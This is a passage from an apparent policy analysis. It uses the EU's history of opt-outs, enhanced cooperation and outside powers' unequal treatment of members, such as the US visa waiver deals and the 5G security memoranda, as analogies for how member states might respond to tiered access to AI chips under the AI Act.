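A member state can also seek an exemption after the vote. The treaty's single-market article, on which the AI Act is based, lets a government ask the Commission for permission to keep or introduce its own rules. The government must justify them on protective grounds, such as health or the environment, so the clause could help a government that wants stricter AI rules but offers little to one that wants looser ones because its companies are short of chips.

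Under the AI Act's preamble, Denmark, and in some circumstances Ireland, need not follow several of the rules on police use of biometric systems, because both countries have older treaty opt-outs in justice policy. Other treaty opt-outs have also carried over into later laws on the same subject, so an exemption in the AI Act is not by itself a sign of tiered access.

### Economic adjustment and sovereignty

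Schimmelfennig and Winzen (2014), in *Instrumental and Constitutional Differentiation in the European Union*, identified two motives that help explain why some differentiations last and others do not.

Instrumental differentiation comes from enlargement and has an economic purpose. A poor country that joins the EU may get extra years to meet an expensive environmental standard. Existing members may keep its workers out for a while, or delay its farm subsidies, to protect their own workers and budgets. Once the economies have adjusted, neither side has much reason to prolong the arrangement.

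Constitutional differentiation comes from treaty changes that give the EU new powers. Some governments and voters object to the transfer of power itself, whatever its economic effects, so their opt-outs can last indefinitely. The Danish and British opt-outs from the euro are the standard examples.

Winzen and Schimmelfennig tested the constitutional motive using Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, which recorded the share of people in each country who saw themselves only as members of their own nation, not also as Europeans. As that share rose from its lowest to its highest level, the estimated chance of a new opt-out rose from almost zero to over 4%. For the countries with the most exclusive national identities, the chance reached about 20% in core state powers but stayed close to zero in other policy areas. A referendum on the treaty raised the estimated chance of an opt-out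 from 1% to 3.4%.

Economic conditions mattered much less. Richer countries appeared more likely to obtain opt-outs only when the researchers excluded eight euro opt-outs under the Lisbon Treaty, which resulted from the eastern members' delayed entry into the currency. A government with too few chips has an economic complaint, and such complaints have seldom led to opt-outs in treaty revisions. They have led to temporary relief when countries joined the EU, but current members can no longer get relief that way.

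However, the sample is small, and Denmark, Britain and Ireland obtained 19 of its 29 new opt-outs. The model therefore largely describes these three countries, and Britain has since left the EU. The sample is also self-selected, because these countries chose to opt out. An existing opt-out raised the chance of another in the same policy from about zero to 10%, and Schimmelfennig and Winzen (2020), in *Report on the dynamics of differentiated integration*, found consistent evidence that earlier differentiation makes further differentiation more likely. Long-standing doubts about the EU may explain part of this link. Another part is automatic, since a country without the euro has no reason to adopt later rules for euro members.

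Tiered access resembles instrumental differentiation in its subject matter, because computing power is an economic resource and a country's shortage may be temporary. It would be closer to constitutional differentiation if a government began to treat control over AI as a matter of sovereignty. But the AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so much of what governments guard most closely already falls outside the common rule. Neither type fits fully, because in both the member usually wanted different treatment or accepted it as a condition of joining.

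### What happened to members that others shut out

*Eastern enlargement and differentiated integration* offers a closer comparison because it separates exemptions, which free a member from a duty, from discrimination, which withholds a benefit. Nearly all the eastern countries that joined in 2004 began with two exemptions and four forms of discrimination. They could subsidise some industries beyond the normal limits and restrict land purchases by foreigners. But they could not yet join the euro or Schengen, and other members could restrict their workers and service companies.

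Existing members could impose these terms because the applicants needed the EU's market far more than the EU needed theirs. A supplier of advanced chips has a similar advantage over most buyers. *Explaining differentiation in European Union treaties* (Winzen and Schimmelfennig, 2016) likewise distinguishes countries with strong national identities, which win opt-outs when treaties are reformed, from poor new members, on which older members impose different terms.

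The eastern members' later conduct offers the closest test in these data of whether exclusion turns governments against common rules. If it does, they should have sought exemptions from EU laws more often than similar countries that had not just been excluded. The paper compares them with Greece, Portugal and Spain, which were also relatively poor and had large farm sectors. In their first years of membership, the eastern countries had fewer exemptions than the southern ones. The numbers converged by about 2012, mainly because southern exemptions expired. Eastern exemptions in regulatory policies such as health and the environment grew towards the end of the 2000s, though from a very low level.

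This is mildly reassuring, but the eastern members were poorer and had less bargaining power, so they may have wanted exemptions they could not get. The paper treats their low number of exemptions as possible indirect discrimination. And since EUDIFF2 does not cover enforcement, a government that resented its exclusion could have applied the rules loosely without affecting the result.

The exclusions also had three features that a supplier's tiers may lack. They had an end date or conditions a country could meet, and by 2013 most had ended for the 2004 entrants. They applied to nearly everyone who joined at the same time, so Hungary had little reason to resent a better deal for Slovakia or to seek one for itself. New members could also vote on later laws, which made further discrimination rare. Equal treatment of the whole group, which tiered access removes, may be one reason the eastern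 exclusions did so little damage.

Countries that are excluded at first may also come to prefer staying out. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland could not adopt the euro when they joined the EU, but their governments later showed little interest in doing so. By 2013 it was hard to tell whether they were still excluded or were choosing not to join. Something similar could happen with AI if a country in a lower tier built its public services around Chinese open-weight models and then stopped asking for American ones. A researcher who looked only at the country's later position might mistake it for a free choice.

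### Differences inside a common law

A member state often does not need an opt-out because EU law already gives it discretion. The AI Act lets each member set its own penalties within EU limits and decide whether its police may use live facial recognition in the few situations where the Act permits it. Two members can therefore treat the same conduct differently while both fully comply. Winzen and Schimmelfennig exclude such rules, which apply to every member but do not require full harmonisation.

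The EU has increasingly preferred regulations to directives in its single-market legislation. Regulations should leave member states less room to diverge, because directives need a national law to carry them out. But *The EU Legislator's Choice of Legal Instrument*, a study of this shift, finds that regulations for the digital single market often contain vague provisions. National authorities have to decide what a vague provision requires until the Commission or a court settles the point, so a lenient authority may be able to apply it loosely.

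Duttle and colleagues found 765 laws with clauses that let members claim an exemption, about as many as had exemptions in force. Counted separately for each member, these clauses created 13,274 opportunities to claim an exemption. Members had only 2,102 exemptions in force from all sources, so governments evidently left most of these opportunities unused. Some may not have needed them, and others may have found it easier to ignore an inconvenient rule than to ask for an exemption. Duttle and colleagues raise this second possibility and suggest combining their data with compliance records.

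Comparing governments' use of exemptions with their record of weak enforcement would be especially useful for tiered access. If governments use one as a substitute for the other, a law with few exemptions may have more hidden differences in enforcement than a law with many. The low rate of exemptions in single-market law would then be a poor guide to how uniformly members will apply the AI Act. It would be a better guide if the same governments tend to do both.

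Formal differences can also make countries look further apart than they are. Denmark remains outside the euro and much of EU justice policy. But Schimmelfennig and Tekin point out that it links its currency to the euro through the exchange-rate mechanism, belongs to Schengen and has an agreement with Europol, the EU's police agency. A country without formal access to joint AI testing might similarly get some of the results through a side agreement.

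### Public opinion

Schimmelfennig and colleagues observe that researchers know more about why differentiation occurs than about how it affects public support. An opt-out might calm a reluctant public by keeping an unwelcome policy out of the country, or it might reduce support by convincing people that their country can do without its partners.

Malang and Schraff, in *How Differentiated Integration Shapes the Constraining Dissensus*, support the second possibility. They argue that citizens and parties get used to opting out and demand more of it, and so come to prefer slower integration. They test this with data that track countries and their voluntary opt-outs from the treaties from 1994 to 2018. Following the same country before and after an opt-out is better than comparing Denmark with Belgium in a single year, because Danes were more sceptical to begin with, but it does not entirely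 remove the problem of self-selection. A government may seek an opt-out just as its public is turning against the EU, in which case support might have kept falling without the opt-out.

Voters can also decide to end an opt-out. Danes voted in 2015 to keep their opt-out from justice policy, but in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, they voted to end the one from defence policy. A shared external threat apparently made cooperation more attractive.

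A supplier's chip limits would also come from outside, but they would affect members unequally, and people might blame different parties for them. Malang and Schraff's data cover only opt-outs that countries chose, so they cannot show how people would react to such limits. Researchers could come closer with a survey experiment that tells all respondents in a lower-tier country about the same chip limit, but attributes it to Washington's security concerns for a random half and to American anger at EU regulation for the other half. If support for the AI Act fell only in the second group, the supplier's stated reason would matter more to the survival of common rules than the shortage.

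## Case histories of opt-outs and enhanced cooperation

Case histories show what happened after a government opted out, which a count of opt-outs does not. The government may have joined later or stayed out permanently, and the other members may have kept their rule intact or changed it to persuade the government to return. The government may also have lost its say over a policy that still affected it. Denmark and the United Kingdom have the longest records of opting out. In enhanced cooperation, by contrast, a group of members went ahead because the full membership had failed to agree.

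### Denmark

In June 1992 Danish voters narrowly rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which created the EU and set a timetable for the single currency. The treaty could take effect only if all twelve members ratified it. At a summit in Edinburgh that December, the other governments accepted four Danish opt-outs, from the euro, defence policy, EU citizenship and supranational cooperation in policing and justice. Danes approved the treaty on these terms five months later, with no change to its text for the other members. The citizenship opt-out became pointless in 1997, when the Treaty of Amsterdam confirmed for every country that EU citizenship does not replace national citizenship. The other three had real effects, and Danish governments have put each of them to a vote.

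| Referendum | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1992 | Ratify the Maastricht Treaty | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| May 1993 | Ratify it with the opt-outs | 56.7% | 43.3% |
| September 2000 | Adopt the euro | 46.8% | 53.2% |
| December 2015 | Choose justice laws case by case | 46.9% | 53.1% |
| June 2022 | End the defence opt-out | 66.9% | 33.1% |

Several Danish prime ministers wanted to end the opt-outs but had to find a time when voters would agree. Anders Fogh Rasmussen announced new referendums in 2007 and dropped the plan after Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty in 2008. In October 2009, a poll found 50% of Danes in favour of the euro and 43% against. By 2011, during the debt crisis, 61% were against. Governments had negotiated the opt-outs in about six months, and two are still in force more than thirty years later.

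Denmark has lost influence without gaining much independence. Because the krone is pegged to the euro, the Danish central bank usually follows interest-rate decisions on which Denmark has no vote. Denmark applies the Schengen border rules as international law. When the other member states adopt a new Schengen measure, Denmark has six months to decide whether to apply it too, and if it refuses, they may reconsider its place in the system.

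Denmark held its 2015 referendum because Europol was moving from an agreement between governments to an ordinary EU regulation, which Denmark could not join. The larger parties proposed to replace the blanket opt-out with a right to choose which laws to join, and had agreed on 22 that Denmark would adopt. After voters rejected this, Denmark negotiated a special agreement that took effect in 2017. Danish police can no longer search Europol's databases directly and have to go through the agency's staff. Denmark attends the management board without a vote. The other members did not soften the Europol regulation to keep Denmark in.

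Denmark ended its EU defence opt-out on 1 July 2022, after a referendum that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and joined the EU framework for joint military projects in May 2023. Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen said at the time that she had no plans for referendums on Denmark's other EU opt-outs.

### The United Kingdom

Britain had more freedom to choose than Denmark. It negotiated opt-outs from the euro and from the social chapter, a set of rules on working conditions, but accepted the social chapter after a change of government in 1997. It stayed out of the Schengen area, but for most new laws on asylum and justice it could decide within three months of a proposal whether to take part. The Lisbon Treaty added a right to leave about 130 older police and criminal justice measures as a block. Britain used that right in 2014 and rejoined 35 of the measures on the same day, including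 the European arrest warrant.

Britain asked to take part in the regulation setting up Frontex, the EU border agency, but the Council refused. In 2007 the Court of Justice upheld the refusal because the regulation built on border rules that Britain had not accepted. This case is closer to tiered access than most of the British record, because Britain wanted to take part and its partners excluded it. Britain did not respond by withdrawing from other police cooperation. Its officials attended Frontex board meetings without a vote and joined some operations case by case. However, the exclusion resulted from Britain's own choice to stay out of Schengen, and Britain could have ended it by joining.

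Exclusion worried British governments more in finance, because euro members might write rules for the City of London. In 2011 the European Central Bank announced that clearing houses handling large volumes of euro trades should be located in the euro area. Britain sued, and in 2015 an EU court annulled the policy, ruling that the bank had no power to make it. When euro members set up a common bank supervisor, Britain secured a rule that decisions of the EU-wide banking authority need separate majorities among participating and non-participating countries. A country in a low tier for access to AI chips can't take the supplier to a shared court or demand a similar voting rule.

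In December 2011, British Prime Minister David Cameron vetoed an EU treaty change on budget discipline. Three months later, 25 of the other 26 members signed the rules as a separate treaty, and Britain had no part in the final wording.

Cameron then negotiated further special terms, including an exemption from the goal of "ever closer union" and limits on benefits for newly arrived EU workers. These would have taken effect if Britain had stayed. In June 2016, 51.9% voted to leave, and Britain left on 31 January 2020.

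Britain's opt-outs probably delayed a crisis in the 1990s. John Major's government struggled to get the Maastricht Treaty through Parliament even with them, and a treaty that committed Britain to the euro would very likely have failed. The opt-outs also kept Britain out of the euro and the passport-free Schengen area, so escaping them was not a reason to vote to leave the EU in 2016.

Britain's opt-outs also made leaving the EU easier because it had no currency to replace. In July 2015, 61% of Greek voters rejected their creditors' terms, but within days their government accepted a new bailout because refusing might have meant leaving the euro. The British government faced no comparable risk. Based on Malang and Schraff's argument, the opt-outs may also have accustomed the British public to standing apart.

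It is harder to show that the opt-outs caused Britain's exit from the EU. Michael Ashcroft, a Conservative peer, surveyed about 12,000 people after they had voted in the 2016 referendum. Among those who voted to leave, 49% said their main reason was that decisions about Britain should be taken in Britain, and 33% named control of immigration and borders. Britain had no opt-out from the free movement of workers, and in 2004 it opened its labour market to the new eastern members when most other members kept restrictions. Denmark had similar opt-outs, and its voters rejected further integration in 1992, 2000 and 2015, yet it remains a member. Most plausibly, opt-outs made leaving easier for a country that had other reasons to go.

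Something similar could happen with AI rules. A government that has built its public services on its own chips and models, or on a rival supplier's, would lose less by breaking with its neighbours on those rules than one that shares their systems.

### How diplomats worked around the opt-outs

In *Opting Out of the European Union* (2014), the Danish political scientist Rebecca Adler-Nissen studied what British and Danish officials did in policy areas their countries had opted out of. She drew on more than a hundred interviews with national representatives and EU officials. The book covers the euro and the policies on borders, asylum, policing and justice.

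In Adler-Nissen's account, colleagues from other countries treated an opt-out as a stigma, a mark of less than full membership. British and Danish officials worked hard to manage it by preparing carefully, offering expertise and helping find compromises, which let them influence even policies that would not bind their own countries. Adler-Nissen concludes that opt-outs may reinforce integration. Governments obtain them to protect sovereignty, but their own diplomats then work to keep the country close to the other members.

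The influence of opted-out states depended on whether their officials took part in the discussions. In justice and home affairs, British and Danish officials sat in the same working groups as everyone else, so their useful suggestions could shape the text even when they had no vote. Finance ministers of the euro countries meet separately in the Eurogroup, usually the day before all EU finance ministers meet, and may settle matters there. Ministers from outside the euro cannot make up for missing that discussion by offering useful suggestions the next day.

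Testing unreleased AI models is more like the Eurogroup. A regulator who can attend meetings and read the results might keep some influence without formal rights, but one who first learns of a model when it goes on sale has little to contribute. Adler-Nissen's work therefore supports the idea that being excluded from practical work does more harm than lacking a vote.

Interviews with diplomats are weak evidence that their suggestions changed a law, partly because diplomats have an interest in describing themselves as skilful. The book also appeared two years before the British referendum. British officials could be constructive partners in Brussels while the public at home turned against membership, so the conduct of officials is a poor guide to whether a country will stay in a common system. Quiet cooperation may even do political damage if voters believe they have kept a policy out and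 later find their government following it.

### How enhanced cooperation works

Under enhanced cooperation, at least nine members ask the Commission to propose a measure in a particular field. If the Commission agrees, the European Parliament must consent and the Council, where all the governments sit, must authorise the group by qualified majority. In foreign policy the Council must be unanimous. Every member may then join the discussions, but only the participants vote, and the law binds only them.

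The EU treaties protect members that stay out of a group in several ways. The Council may authorise the group only as a last resort, after finding that the EU as a whole cannot reach the goal within a reasonable period. The group may not act in fields where the EU has exclusive power, such as customs. It may not undermine the single market, create barriers to trade between members or distort competition, and it must respect the rights of non-participants. Any other member can join later if it meets the conditions. Non-participants may not obstruct the group. A supplier that sorts countries into tiers does not have to give the lower tiers any of these protections.

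Enhanced cooperation does not always avoid a veto. In January 2026 the Council authorised 24 member states to finance a €90 billion loan to Ukraine without the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia. A related change to the EU's budget rules still needed unanimity, so Hungary could delay the loan until April.

Members have used enhanced cooperation rarely, and the outcomes have varied widely.

| Policy | Participants at the start | Participants in late 2026 | Members outside |
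|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce law | 14 | 17 | 10, including Sweden, Poland and the Netherlands |
| Unitary patent | 25 | 25, after Italy joined and Britain left the EU | Spain and Croatia |
| European Public Prosecutor | 20 | 25 | Denmark and Ireland |
| Financial transaction tax | 11 | None, since the Commission withdrew the proposal | All |

### Divorce law and the public prosecutor

The divorce regulation decides which country's law a court applies when, for example, a German and a Spaniard who live in Italy separate. The couple can choose among several laws connected with them. If they don't, the court normally applies the law of the country where they live. Sweden had blocked a rule for all members because it did not want its courts to apply foreign divorce laws stricter than its own. Fourteen members went ahead in 2010, and Lithuania, Greece and Estonia joined later. Greece had been among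 the first countries to request the measure but had then pulled out.

The rule remains unchanged, but no country has begun applying it since Estonia in 2018. Countries outside it face little pressure to join. Sweden, for example, lost its vote on the text, which has little effect within Sweden. Swedish courts work as they did before, and a Swedish couple living in Spain can still ask a Spanish court to apply Swedish law.

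The European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO) has come closest to including every member state. It investigates and prosecutes fraud against the EU budget and large cross-border VAT fraud. The Commission proposed a centralised office in 2013. Some governments worried about their own prosecutors' powers, so the Council replaced this with a college of one prosecutor from each participating country. The compromise weakened the common rule somewhat, but some members still refused to join, and twenty adopted the regulation in 2017.

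The Netherlands and Malta joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO) in 2018, before it began work in June 2021, and Poland and Sweden followed in 2024. That left Hungary as the only EU country outside the EPPO without a treaty opt-out. *Hungary joins EPPO* (Wahl, 2026) describes Hungary's application in May 2026 as a reversal by the new government of Péter Magyar, after years of refusal under Viktor Orbán. Poland had also applied within weeks of a change of government. In both countries, the benefits of membership had not been enough to bring about an application until an election changed the government.

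Hungary's entry took effect on 2 August 2026, leaving only Denmark and Ireland outside the regulation. Both have treaty opt-outs in this field. The European Commission's *acerca de los efectos de la Decisión (UE) 2026/1701 de la Comisión* (2026) explains that the regulation therefore no longer counts as enhanced cooperation and has become part of the *acquis*, the body of EU law that every new member has to accept.

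Although Hungary has joined the EPPO, the office can operate there only from the twentieth day after a Hungarian prosecutor is appointed to the college, according to EPPO's *Hungary* page. Ireland may be next, since its opt-out lets it join individual measures. Telex's *Hungary joins European Public Prosecutor's Office* (2026) reported that the Irish government expects to have the necessary legislation ready by 2027. Denmark cannot join individual law enforcement measures in this way unless its voters change the opt-out they kept in 2015.

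### Why the patent survived and the transaction tax did not

Inventors in Europe traditionally had to validate a patent country by country, often with translations. EU members wanted a single patent, but EU law required unanimity on its languages, and Spain and Italy objected to the proposed system of English, French and German. In March 2011 the Council authorised the other 25 members to proceed.

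Spain and Italy asked the Court of Justice to annul the decision. They argued that the other members were using enhanced cooperation to avoid the unanimity rule and exclude them, that the subject fell within the EU's exclusive powers, and that the Council had not treated the procedure as a last resort. The court rejected these arguments in April 2013. It held that the EU shares power over the single market with its members, and that a group may use the procedure where unanimity has proved impossible. It left the Council considerable discretion over the last-resort condition, noting that governments had discussed many language schemes without success. Spain also challenged the implementing regulations, and lost in May 2015.

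Italy asked to join about two months later, and the Commission confirmed its participation that September. The patent became available only in June 2023, because it depended on a new court that participants had to create by separate treaty. Eighteen countries had ratified that treaty by September 2024. Poland takes part in the patent regulation but has not signed the court treaty, fearing harm to its economy, so unitary patents do not apply there. Membership gave Italy some influence. When Britain withdrew from the court after leaving the EU, Milan obtained a section of the central division, including some work originally meant for London.

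The financial transaction tax began in a similar way. Britain, Sweden and others opposed an EU-wide tax on trades in shares, bonds and derivatives, and in January 2013 the Council authorised eleven members to introduce one. Baert's *Financial transaction tax (FTT)* lists minimum rates of 0.1% for most instruments and 0.01% for derivatives. Participants aimed to start with a narrower tax by 2016. Estonia left in March 2016, the other ten never agreed on a text, and the Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2026. The list of planned withdrawals that the Council received a year earlier gave the same reasons for every proposal, including age and lack of progress, so it does not explain why this one failed.

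A Spanish company can apply for a unitary patent even though Spain has stayed out of the scheme, because the applicant's nationality does not matter. By staying out, Spain gives up coverage of its own territory, a vote on fees and a share of the revenue. It would gain all three by joining, but would have to accept patents in other languages. Its absence does little harm to the participating states, since the only effect on them is that the patent doesn't cover Spain. They could therefore wait for Italy to join without changing the scheme.

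A country that stayed out of the financial transaction tax could gain business, but its banks could still owe the tax. Under the 2013 proposal, a London bank that bought €10 million of shares from a Frankfurt bank would have counted as established in Germany for that trade and owed €10,000 to the German treasury. The British treasury would have received nothing. Britain challenged the plan to tax banks abroad in court in 2013 and lost a year later because there was not yet a tax to annul. Meanwhile, the Council's lawyers had concluded that part of the scheme exceeded the participating countries' jurisdiction. But if those countries had given up taxing banks abroad, trading could have moved to London or Luxembourg to avoid the tax.

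This fits Kölliker's explanation of why tax harmonisation fails to draw in reluctant members. But the tax failed among its own supporters, before outsiders had to decide whether to join. Voting rules probably contributed. As Baert notes, the tax directive needed the agreement of every participant. The main patent regulation needed only a qualified majority of them, although the patent's language rules required unanimity. Italy also joined the patent scheme after opponents had lost a second time in court, so it may have joined partly because it could no longer stop the scheme. France, Italy and Spain have national taxes on some share trades, which suggests that a group can want the same policy and still fail to agree on a common version.

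### Whether a group could adopt stricter AI rules

Suppose nine EU members with good access to chips and models wanted all frontier models to pass an outside safety test before sale, and the other eighteen did not. The unitary patent judgment helps the nine, since it confirms that a group of members may act in single-market matters. But their test would be compulsory and in a field the AI Act already covers, whereas the patent was optional for inventors and no common EU patent existed before it.

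The EU AI Act would be the first obstacle. A measure under enhanced cooperation must comply with existing EU law, and the Act's preamble rules out national restrictions on developing, selling or using AI systems unless the Act expressly allows them. The scope of that rule is open to argument, but requiring a second approval for models that already meet the Act would be an obvious target for a legal challenge.

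The scope of the test would also be a problem. If it covered every model sold in the nine countries, a model lawfully on sale in the tenth could not enter them, which is the kind of trade barrier the treaties forbid. If it covered only developers located in the nine, a developer could move to a country outside the group and keep selling to the same customers, as traders might have done under the transaction tax.

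Even with a well-designed rule, the nine governments would need approval from a qualified majority, which takes at least fifteen of the 27, so they would have to persuade at least six others. They would also have to show that the EU as a whole could not reach the same goal in a reasonable time. That was easier to show for patents, where a single government could block agreement, than it would be for the AI Act, which a majority can amend. A group that had only lost a vote would have a weak case that enhanced cooperation was a last resort.

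Acting alone would not help each government much either. The single-market article lets a member introduce stricter rules after harmonisation only if it has new scientific evidence and a problem specific to that country. Nine governments that share a worry about the same models would have difficulty showing that the problem is specific to any one of them.

Nine EU states using enhanced cooperation would have more freedom to adopt measures that don't restrict trade. They could pay for a joint testing laboratory, share incident reports or create a voluntary certificate that developers might seek because all nine recognised it. The EU AI Act also leaves member states discretion over police facial recognition and allows stricter laws on AI that employers use to manage workers. A separate treaty, like the original Schengen agreement of 1985, would avoid the vote needed to authorise enhanced cooperation,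 but its members would still have to obey EU law.

The same limits apply to governments that want looser rules. Nine member states short of chips could not use enhanced cooperation to exempt their developers from the AI Act, because any law they adopted as a group would have to comply with the Act.

ASEAN members face fewer legal obstacles. The ASEAN Charter allows some members to carry out economic commitments ahead of the rest, a method called "ASEAN minus X", but all members must first agree to use it. A few governments could also sign stricter AI rules among themselves without the others' consent, since the common AI guide is voluntary. But ASEAN has no equivalent of the EU's court or its ban on distorting trade, so neighbours that objected to the stricter rules would have to rely mainly on diplomacy.

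## Cases where an outside power treated members of a bloc unequally

At the start of 2008, the US Visa Waiver Program admitted fifteen EU members and excluded the other twelve, including the Czech Republic. Unlike Denmark and Britain, which asked for their special terms, the Czech Republic did not ask to be excluded. The United States chose which countries to admit, as it does with chip tiers. A decade later, it pressed EU governments one by one to keep Chinese equipment out of their mobile networks. China set up a forum in 2012 that invited central and eastern European states but not the rest of the EU.

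### Bilateral deals for visa-free travel

The Visa Waiver Program lets citizens of participating countries visit the United States for up to 90 days without a visa. The United States admits countries individually, based partly on their security cooperation and partly on the share of their visa applicants it refuses. The EU has a common list of countries whose citizens need no visa, so Americans could travel without one to member states whose own citizens still needed visas for the United States. The twelve excluded members were Greece and eleven countries that had joined the EU in 2004 or 2007.

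A 2007 US law opened the visa waiver programme to countries with visa refusal rates of up to 10%, instead of 3%, if they accepted extra security conditions. In January 2008 American officials gave the European Commission draft memoranda they meant to sign with individual governments. According to the Commission's *Fourth Report from the Commission to the Council and the European Parliament* (2008), the drafts covered several matters under the EU's responsibility, including standards for travel documents and information generated under Schengen rules.

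The Czech Republic was the first to sign a visa-waiver memorandum with the United States, on 26 February. DW's *Visa-Waiver Scheme* (2008) reported that the deal gave the US government more data on air passengers than an existing EU-wide agreement did, and that EU officials thought it broke EU rules. The Czech interior minister, Ivan Langer, said that four years of EU talks had achieved nothing for his country. "A well-fed man does not believe a hungry one," he said. Franco Frattini, the EU commissioner responsible, decided not to sue for the time being, because the memorandum was only an outline and its legality would depend on how the Czech government carried it out. He asked the other governments to wait for a meeting with the Americans in mid-March.

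Most of those that could sign did not wait long.

| Country | Signed a memorandum | Joined the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | 26 February 2008 | November 2008 |
| Estonia, Latvia | 12 March 2008 | November 2008 |
| Hungary, Lithuania, Slovakia | 17 March 2008 | November 2008 |
| Malta | 11 April 2008 | December 2008 |

Frattini told the European Parliament on 10 March that governments trying to get in ahead of the others gave the United States an advantage. Agence Europe's *Commission determined that EU law will be upheld in visa discussions* (2008) reports that most speakers agreed with him and one called the Czech conduct "catastrophic", but a Czech and a Slovak member defended it. Two days later the governments settled on a "twin track". Each could negotiate with Washington on national matters if it respected EU law and kept the Commission informed, while the Commission negotiated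 on the rest. The compromise accepted the bilateral deals but limited them. For example, the Commission and the member states refused to give the United States information from the EU's shared databases on asylum seekers and border alerts.

All seven signatories were in the programme by the end of the year, so negotiating separately appeared to work. Signing may not have been decisive, because Poland, Romania and Bulgaria had refusal rates too high to qualify whatever they signed. But speed mattered, because the United States was again applying the 3% limit by October 2009, according to Agence Europe's *Very mixed results on visa reciprocity*. A country that had spent 2008 waiting for a common EU deal would have faced a harder test than the Czechs did. In terms of the earlier worked model, the chance that a separate deal would bring access was high in 2008 and then fell, which is a strong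 reason for a government not to wait for its partners.

### Why the EU did not retaliate

The EU's visa regulation contains a reciprocity mechanism, which legislators strengthened in 2013, for cases where a country on the visa-free list requires visas from citizens of some member states. The affected member notifies the Commission, which publishes the notification. If the country has not lifted its requirement within 24 months, the regulation provides for the Commission to suspend visa-free travel for that country's citizens for a year, unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

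Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Poland and Romania notified the European Commission that the United States still required visas from their citizens. The 24-month period for resolving the matter ended in April 2016, but the Commission did not suspend visa-free travel for Americans. It warned that a suspension would hurt trade and tourism, and the member governments also preferred to take no action, as the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported when the Parliament demanded a suspension within two months. The Commission said in 2017 and again in 2020 that a suspension would be counterproductive, according to Agence Europe's *Visa reciprocity between EU and US*.

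In March 2021 the Parliament sued the Commission for failing to act (case C-137/21), arguing that the regulation left the Commission no choice once the deadline had passed. The Court of Justice disagreed on 5 September 2023. According to the Court's press release, *The Commission was not required to suspend the exemption* (2023), EU law aims at complete reciprocity but gives the Commission political discretion over whether a suspension is appropriate. The Commission may therefore consider how retaliation would affect the EU's foreign relations.

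Every member would have lost tourists and business visitors if the bloc had retaliated, while only five stood to gain. Citizens of the other 23 already travelled freely and would have risked American counter-measures. The 2008 deals had made the imbalance worse by resolving the grievances of seven countries. A bloc that wanted to answer chip tiers with a common penalty would face the same difficulty, and agreement would be harder the more members the supplier had already satisfied.

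The EU's reciprocity rule still applies to every member, and the common visa list never split, so Americans need no visa for Bulgaria or Germany. But the members excluded from the US visa waiver have lost most of the protection the rule seemed to promise, so the rule is weaker in practice even though its text hasn't changed.

Poland joined the programme in 2019 and Croatia in 2021, after their refusal rates fell below 3%. Bulgaria, Cyprus and Romania were still outside it in late September 2026, according to *Η ΕΕ επιδιώκει ταξίδια χωρίς βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* (Πιτσιλλούδης, Cyprus News Agency, 2026). While they waited, the United States began in 2017 to require candidates to have fully carried out an agreement on sharing crime data, not merely signed it, according to *State of play and way forward as regards the situation of non-reciprocity* (European Commission, 2018).

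Romania's experience is the most discouraging for a country that hopes to earn a better tier. The Biden administration admitted Romania to the US Visa Waiver Program in January 2025, and the Trump administration cancelled the decision that May, before any Romanian had travelled under the programme. Romania's interim foreign minister said in July 2026 that entry depended on political talks and the Trump administration as well as on the visa refusal rate (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania’s acceptance into Visa Waiver program depends on Trump admin*). A month later, *Επαναξιολογούν οι ΗΠΑ το πρόγραμμα Visa Waiver* (Ανδρέου, 2026) reported that Washington was reassessing the whole programme and had admitted no new countries.

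### A common negotiation, once the demand reached nearly everyone

In 2022 the United States announced a new condition for all participants in its Visa Waiver Program. Each country must join an Enhanced Border Security Partnership, which lets the Department of Homeland Security check travellers against that country's fingerprint and other biometric records. This time EU governments chose to negotiate together.

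Propp (2026), in *Negotiating an EU-US biometric information-sharing agreement*, recalls that when the EU tried to negotiate the earlier crime-data agreements as a bloc, the department refused and dealt with each member separately because it expected more leverage that way. All the European participants eventually signed. For the biometric agreement, EU governments invited the Commission in June 2024 to propose a common mandate, which they adopted in December 2025. A note from the Council's Danish presidency (Council of the EU, 2025) warned that parallel bilateral talks would "severely weaken" the EU's position and called a commitment to refrain from them critically important. Some members already had partnerships with Washington, and the mandate (Council of the EU, *Council Decision (EU) 2025/2640*, 2025) requires them to bring those deals into line with the common framework.

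The Commission presented the negotiated text for signature on 10 September 2026. Cuomo's *EU–US* (2026) describes its safeguards. At the end of that month, the Council and the Parliament still had to approve the text, according to the European Parliament's *Enhanced Border Security Partnership* (2026), and each member must then conclude its own agreement on which databases to open. Washington's deadline for these steps is 31 December 2026.

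Propp thinks the department accepted a single EU framework because one set of conditions is quicker to negotiate than two dozen. European incentives had also changed since 2008, because the new condition threatened the visa-free travel that 24 members already had, including the countries with the most influence in the Council. The three excluded members gained less. The mandate repeats the aim of visa-free travel for all EU citizens, but a country outside the programme will remain outside it when the framework takes effect.

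The mandate also lists the AI Act among the laws that the framework must respect. A government bargaining alone could not have waived the Act, but might have been tempted to overlook it. The common front is incomplete because the Council's decision does not bind Denmark or Ireland, which have treaty opt-outs in justice policy that long predate the American demand. Danish officials nevertheless steered the talks that produced the decision.

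### American pressure over Chinese 5G equipment

From 2018, American officials urged allies to keep the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE out of their 5G mobile networks. They argued that Beijing could order the companies to spy on the traffic or shut it down, and warned that the United States might share less intelligence with countries that used the equipment.

Nine EU members in central and eastern Europe signed declarations or memoranda on 5G security with the United States. Romania, Poland and Estonia did so in 2019, and Latvia, the Czech Republic, Slovenia, Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia in 2020. The texts are political commitments that name no company. The Polish declaration commits both governments to consider whether a foreign government controls a supplier without independent judicial review, whether the supplier's ownership is transparent, and whether it has a record of ethical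 conduct. Chinese suppliers, chiefly Huawei, were widely expected to fail these tests.

The EU responded with its 5G toolbox of January 2020, which was based on a risk assessment that all the members had prepared together. It recommended that governments judge how likely a foreign state was to interfere with a supplier, and keep high-risk suppliers out of the sensitive parts of the network, such as the core that routes traffic and holds subscribers' data. The criteria were close to those in the American declarations, so a government could honour both. The toolbox was voluntary because national security remains each member's responsibility.

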